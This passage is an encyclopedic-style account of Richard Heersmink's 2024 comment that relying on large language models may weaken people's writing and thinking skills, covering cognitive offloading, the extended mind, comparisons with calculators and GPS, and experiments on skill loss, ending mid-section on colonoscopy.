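# Richard Heersmink's 2024 comment on large language models and human cognitive skills

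## What the comment claims

*Use of large language models might affect our cognitive skills* (2024) is a two-page comment by the philosopher Richard Heersmink in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* (volume 8, pages 805–806). Heersmink warns that relying on large language models could make people worse at writing and thinking. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text and code on request. This account is based on the abstract in Tilburg University's research record, Heersmink's other writings and texts that describe the comment.

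According to Tilburg University, Heersmink received a doctorate from Macquarie University in Sydney in 2014, held lectureships at three Australian universities and moved to Tilburg, in the Netherlands, in 2022. Most of Heersmink's work concerns cognitive artifacts, which Heersmink (2013), in *A taxonomy of cognitive artifacts*, defined as human-made physical objects that "functionally contribute to performing a cognitive task". A shopping list is one, because it helps a shopper remember what to buy. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, also treat software such as LLMs, online calendars and search engines as cognitive artifacts. Little in this record suggests that Heersmink is a habitual alarmist, and Heersmink's curriculum vitae lists a blog post for the London School of Economics titled "Claims that the Internet damages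 our memory and cognition may be unfounded".

### A fact, a possibility and a demand

The comment's two-sentence abstract opens with the fact that an LLM can produce sophisticated text or code from very little user input. Nobody seriously disputes this. Heersmink and colleagues cite the comment for the same point, describing a new division of labour in which a person enters a question or command and may get back an entire essay. But this capability doesn't show how people generally use LLMs, since a user can also spend an hour arguing with one over a single paragraph.

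Heersmink then writes in the abstract that the ease of producing text "has the potential to impoverish our own writing and thinking skills". This claim is modest because Heersmink does not specify how large the loss would be, what share of users would suffer it or when. A study of people who used LLMs and lost nothing would therefore not refute it, but evidence can show how likely the loss is and under which conditions. "Impoverish" is also broad enough to cover both an adult who gets worse at writing and a pupil who never gets good at it.

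Heersmink is concerned about writing and thinking skills. He does not include memory, which is a little surprising, since older complaints about technology are usually about memory and so is much of his own research. *The hidden costs for your brain from using ChatGPT*, a 2026 RTÉ article that describes Heersmink's warning, cites a study in which students who had written an essay with ChatGPT were less likely to recall a correct quotation from it. That finding is about memory, so it counts as evidence for Heersmink's claim only if poor recall is a sign that the students did less of the thinking.

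The abstract ends by saying that we must understand what the technology does to our cognition and "decide whether this is what we want". Psychologists can study the effects, but experiments cannot settle the decision, because a measured decline in essay writing does not show how much essay writing is worth. Heersmink (2015), in *Extended mind and cognitive enhancement*, had already asked which cognitive skills people want to have in an information society, and how designers could build artifacts that serve well-being while limiting the harm to cognition. The same paper discusses one way to answer, which is to weigh a technology's gains against its losses and accept the losses if the gains are larger. Heersmink objected that the consequences are too hard to predict for anyone to weigh them with confidence, and so called for more research. The 2024 abstract also puts research before the decision.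 It does not specify who "we" are, and a single user, a school and a government would face rather different decisions.

### Offloading, extended minds and deskilling

Another recurring term in the debate is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task, as when a cook sets a phone alarm instead of having to remember the oven. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, the psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that people usually welcome offloading because thinking unaided is tiring and error-prone. Offloading therefore isn't harmful in itself. The alarm harms the cook only if it makes them worse at keeping track over time.

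The extended mind is the thesis that a tool closely integrated into a person's thinking can be part of that person's mind. In the standard example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes names, addresses and plans in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for others. As Heersmink summarises their conditions, Otto must rely on the notebook, trust it, have it to hand and have endorsed its contents in the past.

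The warning can't easily be dismissed by arguing that an LLM can be part of the user's mind in this way, and that the user has therefore hardly become a worse writer. First, the user hasn't previously endorsed text that an LLM has only just produced, so such text fits the notebook model badly. Second, Heersmink uses a distinction from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman that applies even when the tool fits the model well. A pilot with a checklist makes fewer mistakes than a pilot without one, so the pilot and checklist together have a better memory. But the pilot's own memory hasn't improved, and he or she now reads the steps instead of recalling them. Heersmink's 2024 abstract refers to "our own" skills, which suggests he means the skills of the person alone. A person and an LLM could write better together each year while the person's own writing gets worse.

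Deskilling is the lasting loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. For example, someone who has let an LLM answer every work email for two years may struggle to write one unaided. Writers on medicine often make finer distinctions. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" only for the erosion of an ability a clinician already has, and "never-skilling" for an ability that never develops. It adds "mis-skilling", learning a distorted competence from an AI's mistakes. This is a different harm from the impoverishment that concerns Heersmink. The word "deskilling" does not appear in the 2024 abstract, but Heersmink has since used it in the title of an invited online seminar at the University of Exeter in March 2026, *Large language models and cognitive deskilling*.

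### How the loss would come about

The abstract gives no mechanism. Heersmink described one in 2015, when he reported the fears of critics such as the writer Nicholas Carr that if artifacts do all the cognitive work, people will never learn to do it, or will learn and then lose the ability from lack of practice. Applied to LLMs, the mechanism works as follows.

1. The LLM does work that the person would otherwise have done.
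2. The person gets less practice.
3. A skill the person had grows weaker, or a skill the person was learning never forms.
4. The loss shows when the LLM is absent.

The warning needs the whole chain, and it can break at any point.

The argument fails at its first step if the person still does the work. Cash and colleagues imagine a student with a maths problem, who could have an AI submit the answer, read through the AI's solution, ask it for an explanation, or ask only for a suggestion about how to begin. All four are ways of using AI, but only in the first does the student do none of the maths. Similarly, a novelist who asks an LLM to find typing errors in a finished chapter has offloaded little besides proofreading.

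Handing over the work need not reduce practice either, if the person spends the saved time on harder work of the same kind. Calculators are the usual example. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* accepts that they may have weakened people's mental arithmetic somewhat while freeing time for more complex and creative tasks, but adds that people now use LLMs for those tasks too. That leaves fewer harder tasks to move on to. Practice can also drop without anyone noticing. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, stress that people can stop practising one part of a task while still doing the rest. A surgeon who operates every week with an AI assistant will feel in practice, and so, presumably, will an office worker who sends more reports than ever but writes none of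 them.

Whether disuse then weakens a skill depends on the skill. The best evidence that Macnamara and colleagues offer is a study of pilots who had trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with the autopilot on. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls had become "rusty" but was largely intact. Their more intellectual skills had declined badly. They lost track of where the aircraft was and what came next, and they failed to recognise faults in the instruments. Research on skill decay in general also finds that mentally demanding skills fade more than physical ones. Composing an argument on paper is surely mentally demanding, but applying these findings to it is still an extrapolation. Macnamara and colleagues, whose paper is theoretical, knew of no research in 2024 on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

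The same paper reports that practice explains between 0 and 20 percent of the differences in performance between people, depending on the field, which complicates any simple rule of "use it or lose it". People also start from different points and learn at different rates. Anyone can still get rusty, but these findings suggest that the same drop in practice could weaken one person's skills a good deal and another's hardly at all. Occasional practice may also be enough to maintain a skill, which is why the US Federal Aviation Administration advises pilots to fly by hand periodically.

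The last step in the chain comes when the tool is unavailable. Someone whose writing has declined may not notice for years, because the LLM keeps the standard of the finished text high. This makes the comparison RTÉ uses to describe the worry, a muscle that weakens without exercise, a little misleading, since people notice a weak muscle when they climb stairs. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* uses the term "autopilot performance" for the combination of impressive output and fragile learning. Researchers therefore have to look at how well people do a task once the tool is taken away.

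One reply is that losing a skill matters less if the tool is always available. Heersmink raised it in 2015, asking how bad it is to be worse without devices that people carry everywhere. Macnamara and colleagues concede that a decline in human skill may hardly matter where AI performs almost perfectly. The reply has some force, and it will have more as LLMs improve. It is weakest where users have to judge an LLM's output because, as Heersmink and colleagues observe, a person who knows nothing about a topic cannot detect a false answer about it. In such cases, the lack of knowledge harms users even while they have the LLM.

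### Learned skills and basic abilities

Cash and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. Talk of AI making people "stupid" conflates the two. They use "skills" to mean learned behaviours, supported by relevant knowledge, that people carry out to accomplish a task, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. Basic cognitive abilities are general capacities, such as working memory and selective attention, that people use to learn and exercise any skill.

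Cash and colleagues say that people acquire skills through practice, so offloading the practice to an AI will "almost certainly" get in the way. They cite an experiment in which high-school students who could have an AI solve their practice problems later did worse without it than students who had never had it. They add that practice also keeps a skill from fading, citing endoscopists who found fewer growths when working unaided after an AI detection tool was introduced than before. The endoscopy result is weaker evidence because it is a before-and-after comparison and other things may have changed. Cash and colleagues say only that the tool "may have" caused the decline.

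The argument about basic abilities is more hopeful, but indirect. Psychologists have spent years trying to improve these abilities through training. People get better at the tasks they practise, but the improvement rarely spreads to other tasks, and it seems to come from using mental resources more efficiently rather than expanding them. If deliberate training barely improves working memory, offloading to an AI should not weaken it much.

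That inference assumes that gains and losses behave alike, which nobody has shown for AI. Cash and colleagues themselves mention a case that complicates it, since schooling does appear to bring modest changes in basic abilities. Like schooling, LLM use may begin in childhood and last for years, so they leave open what decades of offloading, or offloading from an early age, would do. They conclude that the damage may stay confined to the particular skills people hand over, and that people can avoid even this by staying mentally involved in the work.

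Heersmink's comment predates this distinction by two years, but its wording places it fairly clearly on the side of learned skills. Its title and abstract both refer to skills, and writing is a learned skill. Cash and colleagues think the danger is best supported for skills of this kind. The comment could be entirely right even if LLMs never impaired anyone's working memory.

The meaning of "thinking" is less clear. It could mean skills such as planning an argument, weighing evidence or spotting a bad inference, which people learn through practice and can presumably lose without it. It could also mean general mental capacity, but that would make the warning much bolder, and the evidence from cognitive training counts against it. The phrase "thinking skills" favours the narrower reading. On that reading, a test of how well people build an argument without an LLM would bear directly on Heersmink's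 claim, but a test of how many digits they can hold in mind would not.

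## How LLMs differ from writing, calculators and navigation systems

According to RTÉ, Heersmink likens the worry about LLMs to one found in Plato, that people who could write things down would stop remembering them. RTÉ itself adds, without naming any studies, that research has shown that calculators worsened mental arithmetic and satellite navigation impaired spatial memory. If earlier tools damaged the skills they replaced, LLMs may well do the same, but if they didn't, the warning starts to look like another false alarm. The evidence is mixed, and on calculators it is close to the opposite of what RTÉ reports.

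### Writing and search engines

Plato's complaint comes from the *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who invents writing and offers it to humanity. In the translation that appears in The Baffler's *Think Nothing of It*, a king named Thamus objects that learners will become forgetful because they will stop using their memories, and that they will have "the show of wisdom without the reality". The second objection, which is about understanding rather than recall, is closer to Heersmink's concern, since a student can hand in a good essay written by an LLM without understanding it.

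The evidence on Thamus's prediction is historical rather than experimental. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher argues that books did not undermine memory as Socrates imagined but changed what it was important to remember. That seems right, but Thamus could still have been correct about the narrow skill of memorization. People may be far better off overall than the ancients and still be worse at remembering a long speech.

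Search engines revived the worry. In 2011 researchers described a "Google effect". As Klein and Klein (2025) summarise it in *The extended hollowed mind*, people who know that information will be available later remember less of it and instead remember where to find it. The finding concerns what people bother to store. It does not show that their memories have got worse, because they might remember the information well if they expected to lose access to it.

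### Calculators

With calculators, the skill at risk was basic arithmetic, done in the head or on paper. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) cites a magazine survey from the mid-1970s in which 72 percent of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh graders (about age twelve). Many feared that people would come to depend on the devices.

Researchers then spent decades testing this. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *The calculator analogy*, review four meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) on calculators and other computers in maths teaching. The average effects on calculation, conceptual understanding and problem solving were small to moderate and mostly positive. Pupils who practised with calculators and then sat tests without them gained very little but lost nothing, which is the most relevant result for deskilling. The gains were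 largest where teachers had built lessons around the calculator instead of using it for drills or to check answers.

Kelly and Burkell also note a lack of empirical evidence that relying on calculators harms arithmetic, so RTÉ's claim is poorly supported. The meta-analyses cover pupils in maths lessons, however, so they provide little evidence about adults who last did long division thirty years ago, many of whom are probably slower at it than they were. Kelly and Burkell also point out that pupils typically learn arithmetic before teachers let them use a calculator for it. Those pupils already have the skill when they start relying on the tool, whereas a child may start using an LLM before learning to write an essay.

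### Satellite navigation

The evidence of harm is stronger for navigation, but still thin. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. They used detailed questions to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then had everyone navigate two virtual mazes without any aid.

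In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. Participants saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned that an object lay a little to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had only learned to turn left on seeing the pyramids would go wrong. The test separates people who build a mental map from people who memorise a series of turns, which is roughly what GPS instructions are.

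People with more GPS experience did somewhat worse on the first trial after the change (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze, they drew poorer maps from memory (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). These correlations are weak; at −0.22, GPS experience accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in scores. GPS experience was not significantly related to several other measures, including how quickly people learned either maze.

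It is also unclear what caused what, since people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation because lifetime GPS use was unrelated to how participants rated their own sense of direction. But those ratings were a poor guide to performance, so the comparison would miss bad navigators who think they are good. In one maze, the ratings were unrelated to every measure. In the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse once the pairs had changed.

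Three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, including map drawing (−0.52). These correlations are larger, but the sample is very small and the pattern is inconsistent. Scores on the first trial after the change, which had correlated with GPS use among the original 50, showed no such correlation over the three years (0.05). Scores on the second trial, which had not clearly correlated with lifetime GPS use before, now showed a strong correlation (−0.68).

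Kelly and Burkell report a broader review from 2024, which found that people who rely more on GPS tend to know their surroundings less well and to rate their sense of direction lower. The review's proposed explanation is that the influence runs both ways, with people who are bad at learning their surroundings using GPS more and getting worse as they use it. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, still saw little research on how GPS use relates to navigating without it. There is better support for the narrower claim that people who follow GPS along a route learn less about that route than people who travel it with a map or with no aid. Dahmani and Bohbot cite several earlier studies that found this. Failing to learn one route doesn't mean losing the ability to learn routes, though a driver who never learns any route unaided gets little practice.

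### Who does the work

The difference between calculators and navigation systems may be due to how much of the task each takes over. Kelly and Burkell draw here on Heersmink's 2024 comment, which they say describes two ways to divide work between people and tools. A tool can do a minor, routine part of a larger task, as a calculator does for a pupil solving a complicated maths problem, or it can do most or all of the task, as a navigation system does for a driver.

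An LLM can take over part of a writing task or most of it. A writer who uses one to proofread a document can concentrate on structure and substance, while someone who has it write the whole essay only has to write the prompt and check the result for errors. Kelly and Burkell cite the comment for both examples, which suggests that Heersmink is warning more about a way of using LLMs than about LLMs themselves.

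Heersmink and colleagues develop the same idea in their paper on the phenomenology and epistemology of LLMs. They regard strong computational agency and multifunctionality as distinctive features of LLMs from the user's point of view. Computational agency is their term for how the processing in a task is divided between the person and the artifact. They argue that a person using a word processor still writes the text, although the software makes it easier to type and edit, checks the spelling and suggests the occasional word. An LLM writes the text itself, and they cite Heersmink's comment for this new division of labour.

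Suppose a student has to write an essay on whether cities should ban cars from their centres. The table shows who or what does each step if the student writes by hand, uses a word processor, or types a one-line request into an LLM and submits the output.

| Step | By hand | Word processor | LLM, one-line request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the question | Student | Student | Student |
| Finding reasons and examples | Student | Student | LLM |
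| Choosing a position | Student | Student | LLM |
| Ordering the argument | Student | Student | LLM |
| Composing sentences | Student | Student, with some suggested words | LLM |
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Student | Student and software | LLM |
| Producing a clean copy | Student | Software | LLM |
| Checking that the claims are true | Student | Student | Student, if anyone |

The word processor takes over mostly clerical work at the bottom of the table, while the LLM takes over nearly everything between the question and the final check, including the steps in which students would have had to work out what they thought. The final check is also harder with the LLM, because students have to verify claims they did not look up.

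The last column is an extreme case, however, and a student who asked only for proofreading would be much closer to the middle column. How much "strong computational agency" an LLM has in a task therefore depends on the request.

Heersmink and colleagues also describe generating a whole text from a single command as "a completely new functionality for a cognitive artifact". This is fair for writing, but long before ChatGPT, drivers were handing over nearly the whole task of navigation by typing in an address and following the instructions. LLMs are new in letting people do the same with essays, code and arguments.

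LLMs are multifunctional. Heersmink and colleagues list tasks including answering questions, translating, summarising, writing code, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and holding a conversation. Phones and computers also serve many purposes, but largely because they run many different programs, whereas an LLM is one program. This matters for deskilling because someone who relies on a single-purpose tool such as a calculator can lose only arithmetic, while someone who turns to an LLM for everything could lose practice in several skills at once and would have fewer occasions to notice.

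LLMs also take over steps that search engines left to the user. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that people using a search engine read one or several pages of results to find information, whereas an AI assistant puts together an answer for them. The Google effect concerned facts that people did not bother to remember. With LLMs, they may also stop comparing sources and deciding which to believe.

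Heersmink and colleagues also say that an LLM can feel like somebody. It answers in the first person, takes follow-up questions and admits mistakes when pressed. Users can come to treat it as what they call a "quasi-other", a term from the philosopher Don Ihde. Few people have seen a calculator this way. They argue that this perception and the smooth flow of the conversation can lead people to trust an LLM's answers too much. The argument is mostly conceptual, but if it is right, users will be less inclined to take the one step that the last column of the table leaves to them.

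### Complementary and competitive artifacts

The complexity scientist David Krakauer has proposed a different way to sort cognitive artifacts. He classifies them as complementary or competitive, based on what abilities people retain when the tool is gone. Danaher thought this account was imprecise and offered his own definitions.

A complementary artifact improves the user's performance, and a user who has mastered it can perform at a similar level with a mental version of it. The abacus is the standard example, because expert users can calculate by picturing the beads. A competitive artifact improves performance only while the user has it, and without it the user is "no better (and possibly worse)" than before. The calculator is competitive because it hides its workings, so the user can't learn a method from it. Krakauer feared that people were surrounding themselves with competitive artifacts,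 such as route planners and recommendation systems, and losing their autonomy as a result.

An LLM that writes an essay from a one-line request looks clearly competitive. However, research on calculators, the standard example of a competitive artifact, weakens any inference from "competitive" to "harmful". Pupils tested without calculators were no worse than before. The deskilling claim lies entirely in the words "possibly worse" in Danaher's definition, and classifying a tool as competitive does not establish that claim.

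Danaher also suspected that artifacts lie on a spectrum, and that some fit neither description. He thinks much better with a pen and notepad, and he cannot reproduce them in his head, but they do not do his thinking for him. Some uses of an LLM are probably like this, such as asking for objections to a draft and then answering them oneself.

He also took up Norman's point that artifacts change what the mind has to do, as a checklist does for a pilot. A person with a to-do list has to write it, keep it and remember to look at it, and anyone who counts only the task the list removed will miss these new ones. The novelist R. Scott Bakker concluded that people cannot use Krakauer's distinction to tell good tools from bad ones, since nobody knows what trade-offs AI will bring.

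Danaher accepted much of this but did not find it reassuring. The good outcome with writing does not show that AI will turn out well. The optimistic view depends on people always finding new and equally rewarding mental work after machines take over the old, and he saw no guarantee of that if machines become better than people in every cognitive domain. His examples were recommendation systems and automated messages, but the point applies more strongly to LLMs.

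### Handing over reasoning

Voinea and colleagues distinguish LLMs from calculators by dividing tool use into three stages: the person provides an input, the tool transforms it, and the person interprets the output. A calculator does only the middle stage. When friends split a bill, the calculator can add and divide, but someone has to know which numbers to add and why to divide them. An LLM can do all three stages, because it can frame the problem, work on it and give an answer that already includes an interpretation.

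Voinea and colleagues mention two more differences between calculators and LLMs. A student must still interpret a calculator's result before using it, whereas an LLM's polished essay looks finished, so the student may be tempted to stop there. A calculator also gives the right result if the inputs are right, while an LLM can give a convincing but wrong answer to a good question. Only this last difference shrinks as LLMs become more accurate, and a better LLM probably makes an essay look even more finished. Voinea and colleagues conclude that the comparison is insufficient rather than wrong, since the effect of both tools depends heavily on how teachers and students use them.

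Klein and Klein argue that the comparison with earlier tools works where people offload a procedure or the retrieval of information, but misleads where they offload "integrative reasoning", meaning synthesis, argument and evaluation. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* adds that a calculator follows precise, public rules, so people could still look up how arithmetic works even if everyone's mental arithmetic got worse. They have no similar way to look up how an LLM arrived at a particular argument.

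The line between procedure and reasoning is less sharp than this suggests. Working out a route involves imagery, planning and decisions, and Kelly and Burkell count it as a complex skill. But being unable to find the way without GPS is a fairly contained problem, while being unable to put together an argument causes trouble at work, in court, at the doctor's and in the voting booth. The case for treating LLMs differently rests mainly on how widely people need the skills at risk, and it does not show that anyone has lost them.

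By contrast, Andy Clark, one of the two philosophers behind the extended mind thesis, writes in the abstract of *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which draw freely on resources outside the body. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* quotes him as writing that the brain is "unconcerned about where and how things get done". On this view, someone who reaches the right address has navigated successfully, whether the directions came from the brain or the phone. If people have always thought with tools, thinking with LLMs is not in itself a cause for alarm.

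This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that real thinking has to happen inside the skull, but a weaker one to Heersmink, whose warning is about what a person can do alone. Delegation also isn't always wise just because it is natural.

According to New Scientist, Clark regards the extension of minds into the world as neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that people who extend themselves into online services, including generative AI, are vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack takes those services away. An outage would be a minor nuisance to people who could still do the work themselves, so his worry is serious only if many of them no longer could.

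## What people can do once the LLM is taken away

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) that good work done with an LLM can hide the fact that the user never developed the underlying skill. The natural way to test Heersmink's warning is therefore to give some people an LLM, take it away, and compare their unaided performance with that of people who never had it.

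If a study randomly assigns people to work with or without an LLM, a gap in how well they later perform without it is probably due to the LLM. The LLM users may have lost skill, or they may have stayed the same while the others improved through practice. Missed practice is usually easier to make up than lost skill.

### Why surveys can't settle the question

Much of the early evidence came from surveys. In 2025 Michael Gerlich reported that people who used AI more also offloaded more of their thinking and showed weaker critical thinking. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues describe these findings as cross-sectional, meaning they compare different people at one moment instead of following the same people over time.

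As with GPS, nobody can tell from such a comparison whether the AI use or the weaker critical thinking came first, since people who find analysis hard have more reason to hand it to ChatGPT. Age, education or a dull job might also affect both how much people use AI and how well they score on a critical thinking test. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits with generative AI, raises the possibility of a loop like the one proposed for GPS, in which students delegate more as their own abilities weaken. The loop is plausible, but a single survey can't establish it, because it would show the same correlation if there were no loop and weaker students just liked AI more.

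### Fractions, reading and code

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, call the earlier evidence largely correlational. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and set three more problems. The control group did all 15 without AI.

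The table shows how people did on the final, unaided problems. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the gap between the groups in standard deviations; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Task | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Effect size (*d*) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
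| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass that filter with GPT-5's help. The AI group may therefore have kept more weak participants. In the second experiment they screened everyone with an unaided pretest instead, and the effect fell by more than half. The better estimate for fractions is a drop of about six percentage points after a roughly 15-minute session.

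Liu and colleagues interpret the skipped problems as a loss of persistence. They suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, which makes working alone feel like more effort. The evidence for lost persistence is weaker than the evidence for the drop in correct answers. The difference in skipping was not significant in the second and largest experiment. Participants also received a flat $3.40 whatever they answered, and someone who gives up on a fraction problem under those terms may well persist at work.

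How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the unaided problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. The few who had not used the AI solved 89 percent. These groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have cared more about learning.

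In research at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar pattern among programmers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The 52 participants knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

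The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (*d* = 0.74), or about 15 percent of the marks, though the paper's summary gives 17 percent. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). During the tasks, the typical participant without AI had run into three errors and had to fix them alone, while the typical AI user had run into only one.

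Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked. Twelve relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, in three styles of use whose average quiz scores ranged from 24 to 39 percent. Another 12 asked it for explanations, with or without code, and the averages for their styles ranged from 65 to 86 percent. Each style included only two to seven people, who had again chosen it themselves.

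These programmers started with no skill in Trio, so the experiment can't show that they lost any. It is good evidence of a failure to acquire a skill over an hour.

In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work alone used AI anyway, so the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use AI on the final problems. If people who had just lost GPT-5 were more likely to cheat than the control group, the real drop is larger than the table shows, and if they were less likely to, it is smaller.

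### Coaching and creative thinking

Asking for hints looks harmless in both studies, but neither assigned people to do it. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered experiments with 1,100 people in total. They randomly assigned each participant to get no help, direct answers from GPT-4o, or coaching from it. After three rounds, everyone played the video game Snake for a minute and then worked without help.

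One experiment, with 460 people, tested divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. Participants had two minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object such as a tyre. The direct-answer group saw seven ready-made ideas, while the coached group saw seven prompts, such as what they could replace on the tyre or combine it with. In the unaided round, the coached group's ideas were less original (*p* = 0.009) and more alike (*p* = 0.017) than those of people who had worked alone throughout. The direct-answer group did not differ significantly from either group in originality, and all three groups produced about the same number of ideas. Kumar and colleagues give no effect size for originality, but judging by their test statistic, the type of help explained at most about 2 percent of the variation.

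The other experiment, with 640 people, tested convergent thinking, the ability to find the one answer that fits. Participants had a minute to think of a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". The direct-answer group saw the solution, and the coached group saw five associations for each word. The direct-answer group did best while it had help. On two unaided problems afterwards, it was about as accurate as the group that had never had help (*p* = 0.68). The coached group was 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the group without help (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). The reported statistics imply that the analysis counted each person's two answers as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

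This is nearly the opposite of what the studies of fractions and code would suggest. The coached participants still had to do the thinking, yet they did worse. Kumar and colleagues mention that the coaching was long and may have tired people, and that participants could not reply to it as they would in a normal chat.

The coaching may also have been bad. The task requires compound words, but GPT-4o mostly offered words with related meanings. For "dream", "light" and "break", its suggestions included "nightmare", "lamp" and "fracture", but not the answer, "day". In two of the paper's three printed examples, the solution doesn't appear in GPT-4o's lists. Participants who learned to search this way would have been worse off than those who had learned nothing, which is closer to mis-skilling than to lack of practice.

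Direct answers may have had no effect because Kumar and colleagues never told participants whether their answers to the word problems were right, so people working alone probably learned little that the others missed. In the fraction experiments, everyone who made a mistake saw the correct solution. LLM users may fall behind mainly when practice would have taught them something. The reading experiment fits this explanation less well, since five practice questions seem unlikely to make anyone a much better reader.

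### Essays and critical thinking

None of these experiments involved writing anything longer than a list or some code. The best-known study of writing comes from the MIT Media Lab, where Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. The quotation finding that RTÉ cites comes from this study. Eighteen participants used GPT-4o, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tool, and the researchers recorded everyone's brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG). According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns*, in the first session over 80 percent of the GPT-4o group struggled to quote accurately from the essay they had just written, and none of them managed it perfectly. The other two groups did much better.

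However, people remember less of a text they didn't write, so this is weak evidence of what they could write alone. The fourth session was a better test, though only 18 people took part. Participants who had used GPT-4o now wrote without it, and those who had written unaided switched to GPT-4o. The former GPT-4o users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than practised unaided writers. Kosmyna and colleagues call the harm from this kind of reliance "cognitive debt".

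But this compares people writing unaided for the first time in the study with people who had already done it repeatedly. The Decoder also reports that the former GPT-4o users showed more activity than the unaided group had in its own first session. Their results look at least as much like a lack of practice as like damage, though the former GPT-4o users were also writing on a topic they had seen before.

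Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise more basic problems in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That target is stricter than the usual 80 percent, but 18 people would be too few by almost any standard. They also found that the paper contradicts itself about the final session. Its results section reports that the people who had given up GPT-4o quoted their essays more accurately than those who had just started using it, but its discussion reports the opposite. Stanković and colleagues also doubt that reciting a sentence is a good measure of learning. Kosmyna and colleagues had asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers, which would have been more informative.

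Another of their objections is that the search-engine group quoted their own essays as well as the group with no tool did. If every kind of delegation caused cognitive debt, the search users should have shown some. This is a fair criticism of a broad claim about tools, but it rather supports Heersmink's narrower concern with LLMs, since the search users still had to compose the essay themselves.

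Findings on critical thinking are also mixed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 15 articles about relying too heavily on chatbots for mental work. Five were correlational and only three were experiments. The experiments suggested that using an LLM for one task lowers performance on later tasks. Some studies found a decline in critical thinking and others found no effect, and earlier reviews were inconclusive. One study found that people got worse at the task itself but better at checking and managing what the LLM produced.

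That last result complicates the warning, because checking an argument is also a thinking skill, and someone who supervises an LLM all day gets plenty of practice at it. But Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging gives reason to doubt that people can keep checking arguments well after they stop making them.

### Trained professionals

Students and people learning a new programming library have little skill to lose. Evidence about experts comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI used there is software that flags possible growths in the camera's images, not an LLM, so the evidence is more relevant to deskilling in general than to writing.

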